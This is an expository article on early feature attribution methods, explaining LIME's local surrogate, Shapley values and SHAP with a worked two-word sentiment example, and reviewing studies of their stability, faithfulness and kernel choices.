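# Shapley values, LIME and early feature attribution: the promise and the evidence

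## What feature attribution is and why it looked promising

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's prediction by giving each part of the input a number for its share in the result. The parts, called features, may be the columns of a table, the words of a text or the patches of an image, and each feature's number is called its attribution, or score, usually written φ. The best-known methods are LIME, from 2016, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, from 2017, which divides the prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Another group, designed for neural networks, computes scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Researchers developed these methods to make sense of models too complex to understand directly, and many hoped the scores would also show how to correct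 a faulty model.

### Trained models and black boxes

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as the text of a review, and returns an output, such as the probability that the review is positive. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its outputs match the known answers for a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows. A person can still find the rule in a small linear model, because each feature has a single weight. A random forest, which combines the answers of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, doesn't have a single weight for each feature, and neither does a neural network with millions of parameters.

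Researchers call models of this kind black boxes, though they are not necessarily secret. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) cites Burrell's three barriers to transparency: companies conceal their procedures, most people cannot read code, and the mathematics of machine learning does not match the way humans reason. Feature attribution is meant to address the third barrier, which remains even for someone with full access to every parameter of a neural network.

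One response is to use only models simple enough to read. The other is to keep the complex model and compute an explanation afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, wrote that the second approach is attractive because it does not reduce predictive performance. Attribution methods are post-hoc and local, meaning that they explain one prediction rather than the model's overall behaviour. This restriction is useful because a function that is too complicated to understand as a whole may behave quite simply near one input. Lipton also warned early on that a post-hoc explanation can be plausible but misleading, especially if its designers tune it to satisfy the people who ask for it. Researchers now use the word "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes.

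### What an attribution claims

A sentiment model might receive the review "not good" and output a 0.1 probability that the review is positive. To learn what each word contributed, we can rerun the model with one or both words masked (replaced by a neutral placeholder).

| Words left visible | Output (probability of positive) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.1 |

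The table is an example of a value function, v(S), which assigns a model output to every set S of features that are present. Here v(∅) = 0.5 and v({not, good}) = 0.1. The baseline is the input that stands for absence, in this case the fully masked review. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain that a baseline is necessary because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. They suggest a black picture as the baseline for images, and for text a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent the words.

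An additive explanation claims that the prediction equals the baseline output plus one score per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, write the general form as

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

where M is the number of features and z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. For the review, with everything present, this becomes 0.1 = 0.5 + φ(not) + φ(good), so the two scores have to sum to −0.4. The requirement that scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output goes by the name of completeness; other authors call it efficiency or local accuracy.

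Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it between the words. Scores of −0.4 and 0 satisfy it, and so do −0.8 and 0.4. The table alone doesn't determine the division either, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present. Adding "good" to a blank review raises the output by 0.4, while adding it to "not" lowers the output by 0.3. If the two words had independent effects, "not" would lower the output by 0.1, "good" would raise it by 0.4, and the model would output 0.8 for "not good" instead of 0.1. The difference of 0.7 is an interaction, an effect that the words have only in combination. A method that gives each word one number must assign the interaction to one word or split it between them.

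The example is artificial, but *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) contains a similar real one. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to the sentence "This is not bad" and two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network that represents whole sentences as vectors. For the neural network, LIME gave both "not" and "bad" a positive weight, although only the combination of the two words was responsible for the positive prediction. They presented this result as a success, and used the same kind of bar chart for both classifiers.

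### The demand for explanations around 2016

By the mid-2010s the most accurate models were often the hardest to understand, and the standard example of why that could be dangerous came from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance.) But a separate system of readable rules, trained on one of the project's datasets, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive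 care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients at greatest risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing, and they knew several ways to fix it. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For example, the networks might have rated pregnant patients as low-risk too, if those patients had also received aggressive treatment. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead.

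On pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that a model could be both readable and accurate. Their model, a sum of curves for single features and pairs of features, reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. But the dataset had only 46 features per patient, each with a medical meaning. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (2016), a position paper, listed text and images among the domains where interpretable models had not performed competitively.

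Asthma in the pneumonia data is a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, found another in 20 newsgroups, a widely used collection of messages from online discussion groups. They trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the messages kept back for testing. But it relied partly on the word "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Testing on messages from the same collection could not reveal the problem, because they contained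 the same headers. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had published classifiers for this task without noticing it. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. In computer vision, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used an attribution method to look for flaws and biases in two standard image collections.

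Politicians and journalists were also asking how algorithms reached decisions about credit, jobs and, in some courts, whom to release or detain. In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in 2018 with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman read these provisions as effectively creating a right to explanation, though *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) denied that the regulation contains a legally binding one. Goodman and Flaxman wrote that an explanation should, at a minimum, give an account of how input features relate to predictions. They called algorithms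 that measure the influence of each input, with only black-box access to the model, a promising line of research.

Public funding followed with *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a funding call from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA observed that the highest-performing methods are often the least explainable and invited proposals for a four-year programme. It suggested three strategies: modifying deep learning so that its internal representations are easier to explain, developing better interpretable models, or experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer an approximate explanation. LIME was its example of the third. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site of its software toolkit. A slide in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* by the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), listed the questions a user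 should be able to ask a system, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?"

### Five reasons for optimism

Attribution's proponents gave five reasons to think it met this demand. Researchers have since tested all five, but the proponents' original claims are presented first.

LIME needs only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, so Ribeiro and colleagues could offer it for every existing classifier and for "ones that are yet to be proposed". Their companion paper on model-agnostic interpretability argued that a company could replace its model without retraining its staff to read a new kind of explanation, and could compare two candidate models even if one was a set of rules and the other a neural network. Developers would also no longer have to choose a weaker model to keep it readable. Gradient methods need more access because they use the network's internal derivatives,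 but Sundararajan and colleagues stressed that their method required no modification of the network.

LIME's explanations are short and use terms the reader understands. A modern text classifier converts words into embeddings, long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. LIME can still give scores for words, because it removes words from the input and measures how the output changes. For images, it scores patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The user also sets the length of the list, which matters because nobody can take in hundreds of weighted features at once. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that diagnoses flu. The doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" against it, and can compare this with medical knowledge before deciding whether to trust the prediction.

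Feature attribution also looked promising because some methods had mathematical support. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that attributions are hard to check by experiment. Suppose a tester deletes the pixels with the highest scores and the model's confidence falls. The scores may have been right, or the altered image may be unlike anything the network saw in training. If the scores look odd, the fault may lie with the method or with the model. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore wrote down properties, or axioms, that any reasonable method should have, and looked for a method that has them. One axiom is that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. They proved that their method, Integrated Gradients, is the only one within a broad class that always gives equal scores to features with identical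 roles and values. Lundberg and Lee also proved a uniqueness theorem. Among additive explanations, only one has three properties they considered desirable, including completeness, and its scores are the Shapley values. To a practitioner faced with half a dozen competing methods, this looked like a way to settle which one to use.

Scores were also quick enough to compute for everyday work. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. For Inception, a large image network from Google, it took about ten minutes. The size of the training data made no difference, because LIME does not use that data. Integrated Gradients needed between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network's gradient. Free software also made the work easier. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic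 Explanations (LIME)* (2016), a plain-language introduction to their package, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin obtained an explanation with one line of code.

The most ambitious hope was that attribution scores would show developers what to change in a model. Lundberg and Lee wrote that a correct interpretation "provides insight into how a model may be improved", and Sundararajan and colleagues likewise held that understanding a network's behaviour lets its developers improve it. But DARPA, in its call for proposals, ranked correcting mistakes as the most sophisticated thing an explanation could make possible, and judged that most techniques of the time could not support it.

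Feature attribution still had some early results in its favor. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME explanations of the newsgroups classifier to online workers with no training in machine learning, and asked them to mark words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and after three rounds the classifiers did much better on the web pages about religion.

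Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built the correction into training. An expert marks the features that should be irrelevant to a given example, and training penalizes the model when its output is sensitive to them. The penalty leaves those features in the data, which helps if the expert's marks are imprecise. Ross and colleagues reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behaviour, then forcing them to agree with expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge.

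## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides random parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. Researchers call this linear model a surrogate because it stands in for the complex model near one input. Its weights are the attribution scores, so the scores depend on how LIME alters the input and on how much each altered copy counts in the fit.

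### The algorithm

LIME starts with a list of parts of the input that a person would recognize, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. For a text, the parts are its distinct words, and for an image they are patches called superpixels. A string of ones and zeros describes any altered copy of the input, with 1 for each part that is present and 0 for each that is absent. An absent word disappears from the text wherever it occurs, and an absent patch turns grey.

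LIME cannot simply remove a column such as age from a table, so it usually divides each numeric column into four ranges that hold equal shares of the training data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). A 1 means that the altered row falls in the same range as the original for that column.

To make an altered copy of a text, LIME draws at random how many words to remove and then which ones. The default is 5,000 copies, according to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. LIME feeds every copy z to the model and records the output f(z). It also gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input x:

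π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance, such as cosine distance for text or Euclidean distance for images. The formula is an exponential kernel of width σ, and it gives an unaltered copy a weight of 1. When σ is small, only the copies closest to the original have much weight, and increasing σ gives more weight to distant copies until nearly all of them count.

LIME then looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

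L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The string of ones and zeros for the copy z is written z′. The loss L is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by the weight of its copy. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a linear model with at most K non-zero weights and to infinity for any other, so K is the maximum length of the explanation.

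Finding the best K features exactly would take too much computation, so LIME approximates. It first selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that forces most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The released software for text differs slightly in that it uses ridge regression, which penalizes the squared weights and so pulls them all towards zero.

### The scores for "not good"

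The two-word review from the previous section has only four versions, so we can fit the surrogate to all of them without random sampling. Suppose that the full text has weight 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the blank text 0.1. The surrogate has a constant b and one score per word, and the fit minimizes

1·(0.1 − b − φ(not) − φ(good))² + 0.5·(0.4 − b − φ(not))² + 0.5·(0.9 − b − φ(good))² + 0.1·(0.5 − b)²

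The solution is b = 0.97, φ(not) = −0.66 and φ(good) = −0.16.

| Words left visible | Weight | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| "good" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| none | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.97 |

The surrogate is close to the model on the full text and far off on the blank one, where errors get little weight in the fit. The scores do not satisfy completeness either. They sum to −0.82, although the model's output for the review is only 0.4 below its output for the blank text.

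Other weights give other scores:

| Weights (full text, one word, blank) | φ(not) | φ(good) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.66 | −0.16 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.0003 | −0.80 | −0.30 |

The weights in the last row follow from the default text kernel as Mardaoui and Garreau describe it. A linear surrogate can give "good" only one score, which must lie between the word's effect alone (+0.4) and its effect after "not" (−0.3). The weights determine where in that range it falls. With equal weights, "good" counts slightly in favour of a positive prediction, but with the default kernel it counts clearly against one.

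### Simulated tests of the scores

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models whose features they already knew. They used 1,600 of 2,000 book reviews and 1,600 of 2,000 DVD reviews to train two kinds of readable classifier, sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, and limited each classifier to at most ten words for any one review. LIME then explained the prediction for each remaining review, using 15,000 altered copies and listing ten words. On average, the lists contained more than 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

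A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees. Removing one word at a time often has no effect on a tree's prediction, whereas LIME removes many words at once. But these classifiers were an easy case for LIME because they used single words as features, the same units LIME removes. The test also checked only whether a word appeared in the list, not the size or sign of its score.

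A second test used models that are harder to interpret, including a random forest of 1,000 trees on word embeddings. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and labeled a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features. A simulated user, given only the explanation, tried to identify these predictions by removing the untrustworthy features from the surrogate and checking whether its prediction changed. For all four types of classifier, the user identified trustworthy predictions more accurately with LIME than with any of the three alternatives.

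### Choosing which predictions to show

One explanation reveals little about a model as a whole, and reading thousands would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small number of predictions for a person to inspect.

Submodular pick starts with a table of scores W, with one row per prediction and one column per feature. The importance of feature j is the square root of its summed absolute scores, I(j) = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), so a feature that matters in many explanations ranks high. The coverage of a set of predictions is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. The procedure adds predictions one at a time, choosing the one that increases coverage most. If the set already includes an explanation with the word "Posting", a second explanation that contains only "Posting" does not increase coverage.

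Coverage is submodular, which means that adding a prediction to a set never increases coverage by more than adding it to a smaller subset would. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. A practical drawback is that LIME must explain every candidate before selection can begin. The procedure also does not carry over directly to images, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem open.

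Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of random forests. To the review data they added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other during training and validation, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They kept pairs of forests whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%, so that validation accuracy could not identify the better one. A simulated user looked at a few explanations, marked any artificial features in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest more often than any other combination of explanation and selection methods. Its advantage over LIME with randomly chosen predictions was greatest when the user saw only a few explanations. The simulated user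 recognized every artificial feature it was shown, which a real person might not. They also ran trials with people.

### The width of the kernel

The user has to decide how close to the original input counts as near, and there is no established rule for this. To study the effects of this choice, Garreau and von Luxburg derived the scores that LIME approaches on tabular data as the number of samples grows. They took the simplest case, a model that is itself linear. They found two properties that a user would want: the scores are proportional to the model's gradient, and features that the model ignores get a score of zero.

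However, the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. One of their examples is the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that have no effect. x₁ and x₂ are equally strong, but at a width of 1 LIME gives them scores of about 11.4 and −4.1. In this setting, the score of a numeric column compares the model's weighted average output inside the original's range with the average outside it. At a width of 0.53, the average value of x₂ happens to be the same inside and outside, so x₂ gets a score of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the scores.

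Garreau and von Luxburg's second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), extended the analysis to the default software and to more kinds of model. LIME still ignored the columns a linear model does not use. But for models that cut the data into regions, as decision trees do, it produced artifacts that could mislead a user.

The results for text are similar. Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula for the scores and compared it with 100 runs of the default software. For a linear model, a word's score is roughly its weight in the model multiplied by its value in the input, times a constant of about 1.36. This supports the good recall in the simulated tests. But when they varied the kernel width for one restaurant review, the score for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They saw no principled reason for the default width of 0.25.

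### Repeated runs and similar inputs

Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained one image twice, using 16,384 altered copies each time. The two explanations overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They traced the problem to the weights. With the default kernel width for images, 0.25, a copy of a 20-patch image has a weight of about 10⁻⁷ if one patch is hidden and about 10⁻⁷⁰ if half are. Only about 2 in 100,000 random copies have at most one hidden patch, so even a sample of 16,384 will usually include none. The weighted errors then add almost nothing to the loss, so the ridge penalty pulls all the scores towards zero, and what remains of them is largely noise.

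Tan and colleagues proposed drawing the copies close to the original, instead of drawing them from everywhere and then giving most of them little weight. This version approaches the same scores as LIME with far fewer samples. They also proposed variants that make small random changes to the image instead of blanking out whole patches, which keeps the copies closer to the original.

*Inpainting Insights*, a 2026 study of image explanations, found more stable results. It ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, and the rankings of the ten most important patches agreed well across runs, with an average concordance of 0.889, where 1 is perfect agreement.

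LIME's explanations of images depend on how the image is divided into patches. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They changed only the method of dividing the page and measured the rank correlation between repeated runs. The correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, a common way of making superpixels, 0.93 when each patch was a block of text, and 0.98 with a plain grid of 16 rectangles. With fewer patches, LIME has fewer scores to estimate from the same number of samples. Although the grid was the most repeatable, text blocks gave more accurate explanations. Restoring the top-ranked parts of a blanked page brought back the network's confidence faster with text blocks than with the grid.

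LIME's explanations vary less between runs on tabular data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, using 12 features. Two LIME runs ranked the features with a typical correlation of 0.944, and the three most important features usually stayed the same. KernelSHAP, which fits a similar regression with a different kernel to estimate Shapley values, reached a correlation of 0.997. But it used far more computation, about 60,000 model evaluations per explanation (1,500 combinations of features with 40 background rows each) against LIME's 5,000.

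LIME can be as faithful as SHAP even though it is noisier. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a faithfulness score for feature rankings, with random rankings scoring about 0. LIME scored 0.71 on a dataset of Californian house prices and 0.31 on one of wine quality, while SHAP scored 0.63 and 0.29.

Another kind of instability appears when the input itself changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that near-identical inputs with near-identical predictions should have similar explanations. They measured this with the ratio

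‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the list of scores for input x. For each x they searched a small neighbourhood for the x′ that makes the ratio largest. They found pairs of almost identical houses in a Boston housing dataset whose explanations differed considerably. When they added faint noise to images of handwritten digits, the classifier's confidence barely moved, but the explanations changed, and LIME's changed dramatically.

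The ratio is an imperfect measure of LIME's faults. It includes the random variation between runs, which LIME would show even if x and x′ were the same. Some models also behave differently at nearby points, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledged. They suggested that someone debugging a model may want to see this behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs a stable explanation.

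Making LIME more stable often means giving up something else. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a variant that uses only real training examples instead of random samples. This variant gives the same answer every time, but may fit the model badly in regions with few examples. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the scores of another variant, for continuous inputs, can change as the input changes. The limit is the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the size of the random changes to the input. Halving σ makes the explanation more local but doubles the limit.

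### What a linear fit over patches leaves out

More samples would remove the noise, but the surrogate would still be linear. One model that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME correctly gives all three words high scores and the remaining words scores near zero. But the scores don't show that "food" is enough by itself while the other two words work only as a pair.

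*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives a harder case, a model that switches between two formulas. The output depends on x₁ and x₂ if x₆ is zero or less, and on x₃ and x₄ otherwise. For an input with a negative x₆, small changes to x₃ and x₄ have no effect, so a local explanation should give both zero importance. LIME has trouble doing this because its samples also vary x₆ and therefore mix the two formulas. Shapley values have the same problem. The paper's alternative sorts inputs into groups in which the same features matter, then measures importance within each group.

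Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated that a linear surrogate might fit poorly and suggested telling the user how well it fits. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In Patel's experiment the median R² was only 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations had a value below 0.5. A high R² is not always reassuring, because it uses the same weights as the fit. For the review "not good", with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, R² is 0.85, even though the surrogate has no term for the interaction that decides the prediction. With the default text kernel it is almost 1, because the blank text has almost no weight and the surrogate's three numbers can always fit the other three versions.

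Several recent modifications of LIME replace its linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, whose surrogate can fit curves. In tests on diabetes and wine data at the default kernel width, HF-LIME had a lower median error than LIME for all three types of classifier. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-shaped neural network instead. These surrogates can represent interactions between features, but they lose the single weight per feature that made LIME's explanations so easy to read.

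A surrogate can only describe patterns that the chosen parts of the input capture. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The colour runs through the whole image, so showing or hiding individual patches cannot explain the label.

Patches of the wrong shape can also hide a spurious feature. Many documents in the collection that Telnoff and colleagues used carry a printed identification code that reveals the document's type, and earlier studies had shown that neural networks rely on it. When the patches were blocks of text, LIME ranked the code as the most important patch in 15 of the 60 documents they examined. They then explained the same 15 predictions using patches made by SLIC, a standard superpixel method that tends to merge the small code with the background around it. The code was among the top five patches in only 5 of the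 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39, so an analyst who used the SLIC patches would probably have missed it.

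## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among the features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's joint payoff among its members. SHAP applies the rule to a prediction by treating the features as the members and the model's output as the payoff. LIME's scores depend on a kernel width that users choose with little guidance, whereas Shapley started from a short list of conditions and proved that only one division meets them all. Much of SHAP's appeal comes from that proof.

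### Sharing a joint payoff

Suppose that several people can earn money together, and that we know how much every possible subgroup would earn without the others. Game theorists call the people players and a subgroup a coalition, and they write v(S) for the earnings of coalition S. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in earnings when that player joins:

Δ(i, S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

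A player may be worth a lot to one coalition and little to another, so Shapley took an average. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each receives their marginal contribution to the coalition already present. The Shapley value of player i is the average of this payment over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ Δ(i, Sᵢ)

Here M is the number of players, the sum runs over all M! orders, and Sᵢ is the set of players who arrive before i in a given order. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In *Shapley Value*, Hart (2008) calls it a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics.

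Many orders place the same players ahead of i, so the formula can also run over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · Δ(i, S)

The sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In the review "not good", the two words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. There are only two orders.

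| Order | "not" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good" first | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The scores sum to −0.4, which is 0.1 minus 0.5, so they satisfy completeness. The Shapley value for "good" is positive, but LIME with its default kernel gave the word a negative score from the same four outputs. LIME puts most weight on versions close to the full text, where adding "good" to "not" lowers the output. The Shapley value gives equal weight to the case where "good" appears alone and raises the output.

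### How the axioms fix the scores

Shapley's conditions, or axioms, are as follows in their usual modern form:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same score.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if the values of two games are added together, coalition by coalition, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of their scores in the two games.

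The review shows why these leave only one answer. The model's outputs for it are the sum of a constant, 0.5, and three simple games. In the first game, "not" lowers the output by 0.1 and "good" has no effect. In the second, "good" raises the output by 0.4 and "not" has no effect. In the third, the output falls by 0.7 only when both words are present.

Dummy and completeness determine the first two games, giving −0.1 to "not" and +0.4 to "good". In the last game the words have identical roles, so symmetry and completeness give each −0.35. Additivity then lets us add the results, which gives −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05 for "good". Any game breaks down into simple pieces like these, one for each coalition, so the same argument works for any number of players. It also shows that the Shapley value splits an interaction equally among the features involved.

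### From regression to single predictions

Statisticians applied this idea to models long before SHAP. When the predictors in a linear regression are correlated, it is hard to say how much each one contributes to the fit. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace the Shapley solution to Kruskal in 1987 and to Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001. Here v(S) was the R² of a regression fitted on the subset S of predictors, so ten predictors required 1,024 regressions. The scores described a whole dataset rather than a single prediction.

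Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended the method to single predictions. Their first version, from 2009, still trained a separate model for every subset of features, according to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey by Covert, Lundberg and Lee. The next version used one trained model and simulated a missing feature by averaging the output over random values of that feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also reduced the computation by sampling the marginal contributions instead of calculating all of them. Their 2010 argument for the axioms, quoted in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), was that the scores would reflect any effect the features might have on the output.

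Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick published in 2016, borrows from causal inference. It replaces the missing features with independent random values, which breaks their correlation with the known features and so simulates an intervention on the input. *RankSHAP* (2024) notes that Datta and colleagues justified their scores with a different set of axioms, which Young proposed in 1985. Lundberg and Lee used the same axioms in 2017.

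### One additive form for six methods

By 2017 there were many attribution methods with no obvious relation to each other. Lundberg and Lee observed that six of them produce explanations of the same additive form, a baseline output plus one score per feature. Three were the Shapley methods above. The others were LIME and two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output back through the network towards the inputs.

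These methods represent absent features differently. LIME deletes absent words, while DeepLIFT replaces an absent feature with a reference value that the user chooses as typical and uninformative. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons set to zero.

Lundberg and Lee then proposed three properties that the scores should have. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution stays the same or increases, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. Suppose developers retrain the sentiment model and its output for "not good" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while the other three outputs stay the same. "Good" now lowers the output by only 0.1 after "not", and still raises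 it by 0.4 when alone. Its Shapley value rises from 0.05 to 0.15, which satisfies consistency.

Lundberg and Lee's first theorem states that the Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. If so, any additive method that gives other scores must violate local accuracy or consistency. LIME's scores for "not good", for example, violate local accuracy. They presented SHAP values as the common measure that the six methods approximate, and defined v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

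### The Shapley kernel

LIME's designers chose its kernel by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee asked whether some other kernel would make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and their second theorem gives one. The regression must use squared errors, no complexity penalty, and the weights

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|)]

where |z′| is the number of features present in an altered copy and C(M, |z′|) is the number of different copies with that many features. If all the features are present, or none, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must then match the model exactly on the full input and on the blank one, which guarantees completeness.

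For the review, M = 2 and each one-word version has a weight of 1/(2 · 1 · 1) = 0.5. The infinite weights force the constant b to equal 0.5 and the two scores to sum to −0.4. The fit then minimizes

0.5 · (0.4 − 0.5 − φ(not))² + 0.5 · (0.9 − 0.5 − φ(good))²

Substituting −0.4 − φ(not) for φ(good) leaves one unknown, and the minimum is at φ(not) = −0.45 and φ(good) = +0.05. The regression therefore gives the same scores as the average over orders.

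The new surrogate matches the model exactly on the full and blank texts but fits the other two poorly. It outputs 0.05 for "not" alone, where the model outputs 0.4, and 0.55 for "good" alone, where the model outputs 0.9. LIME's surrogate made its largest error on the blank text. No linear surrogate can fit all four outputs, and the kernel determines how large the error is on each text.

The Shapley kernel also drops LIME's preference for copies near the input. With ten features, a copy with nine features present and a copy with only one both have a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five has a weight of about 0.0014. Nearly empty inputs thus count as much as nearly complete ones, although the training data may have contained nothing like them.

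*Explaining by Removing* identifies the scores that several other kernels produce. The table applies these results to the review.

| Versions that count in the fit | Resulting score | φ(not) | φ(good) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text and texts with one word removed | Effect of removing one word | −0.80 | −0.30 | −1.10 |
| Blank text and texts with one word | Effect of adding one word to a blank text | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
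| All versions, equally | Banzhaf value | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| All versions, with the Shapley kernel | Shapley value | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

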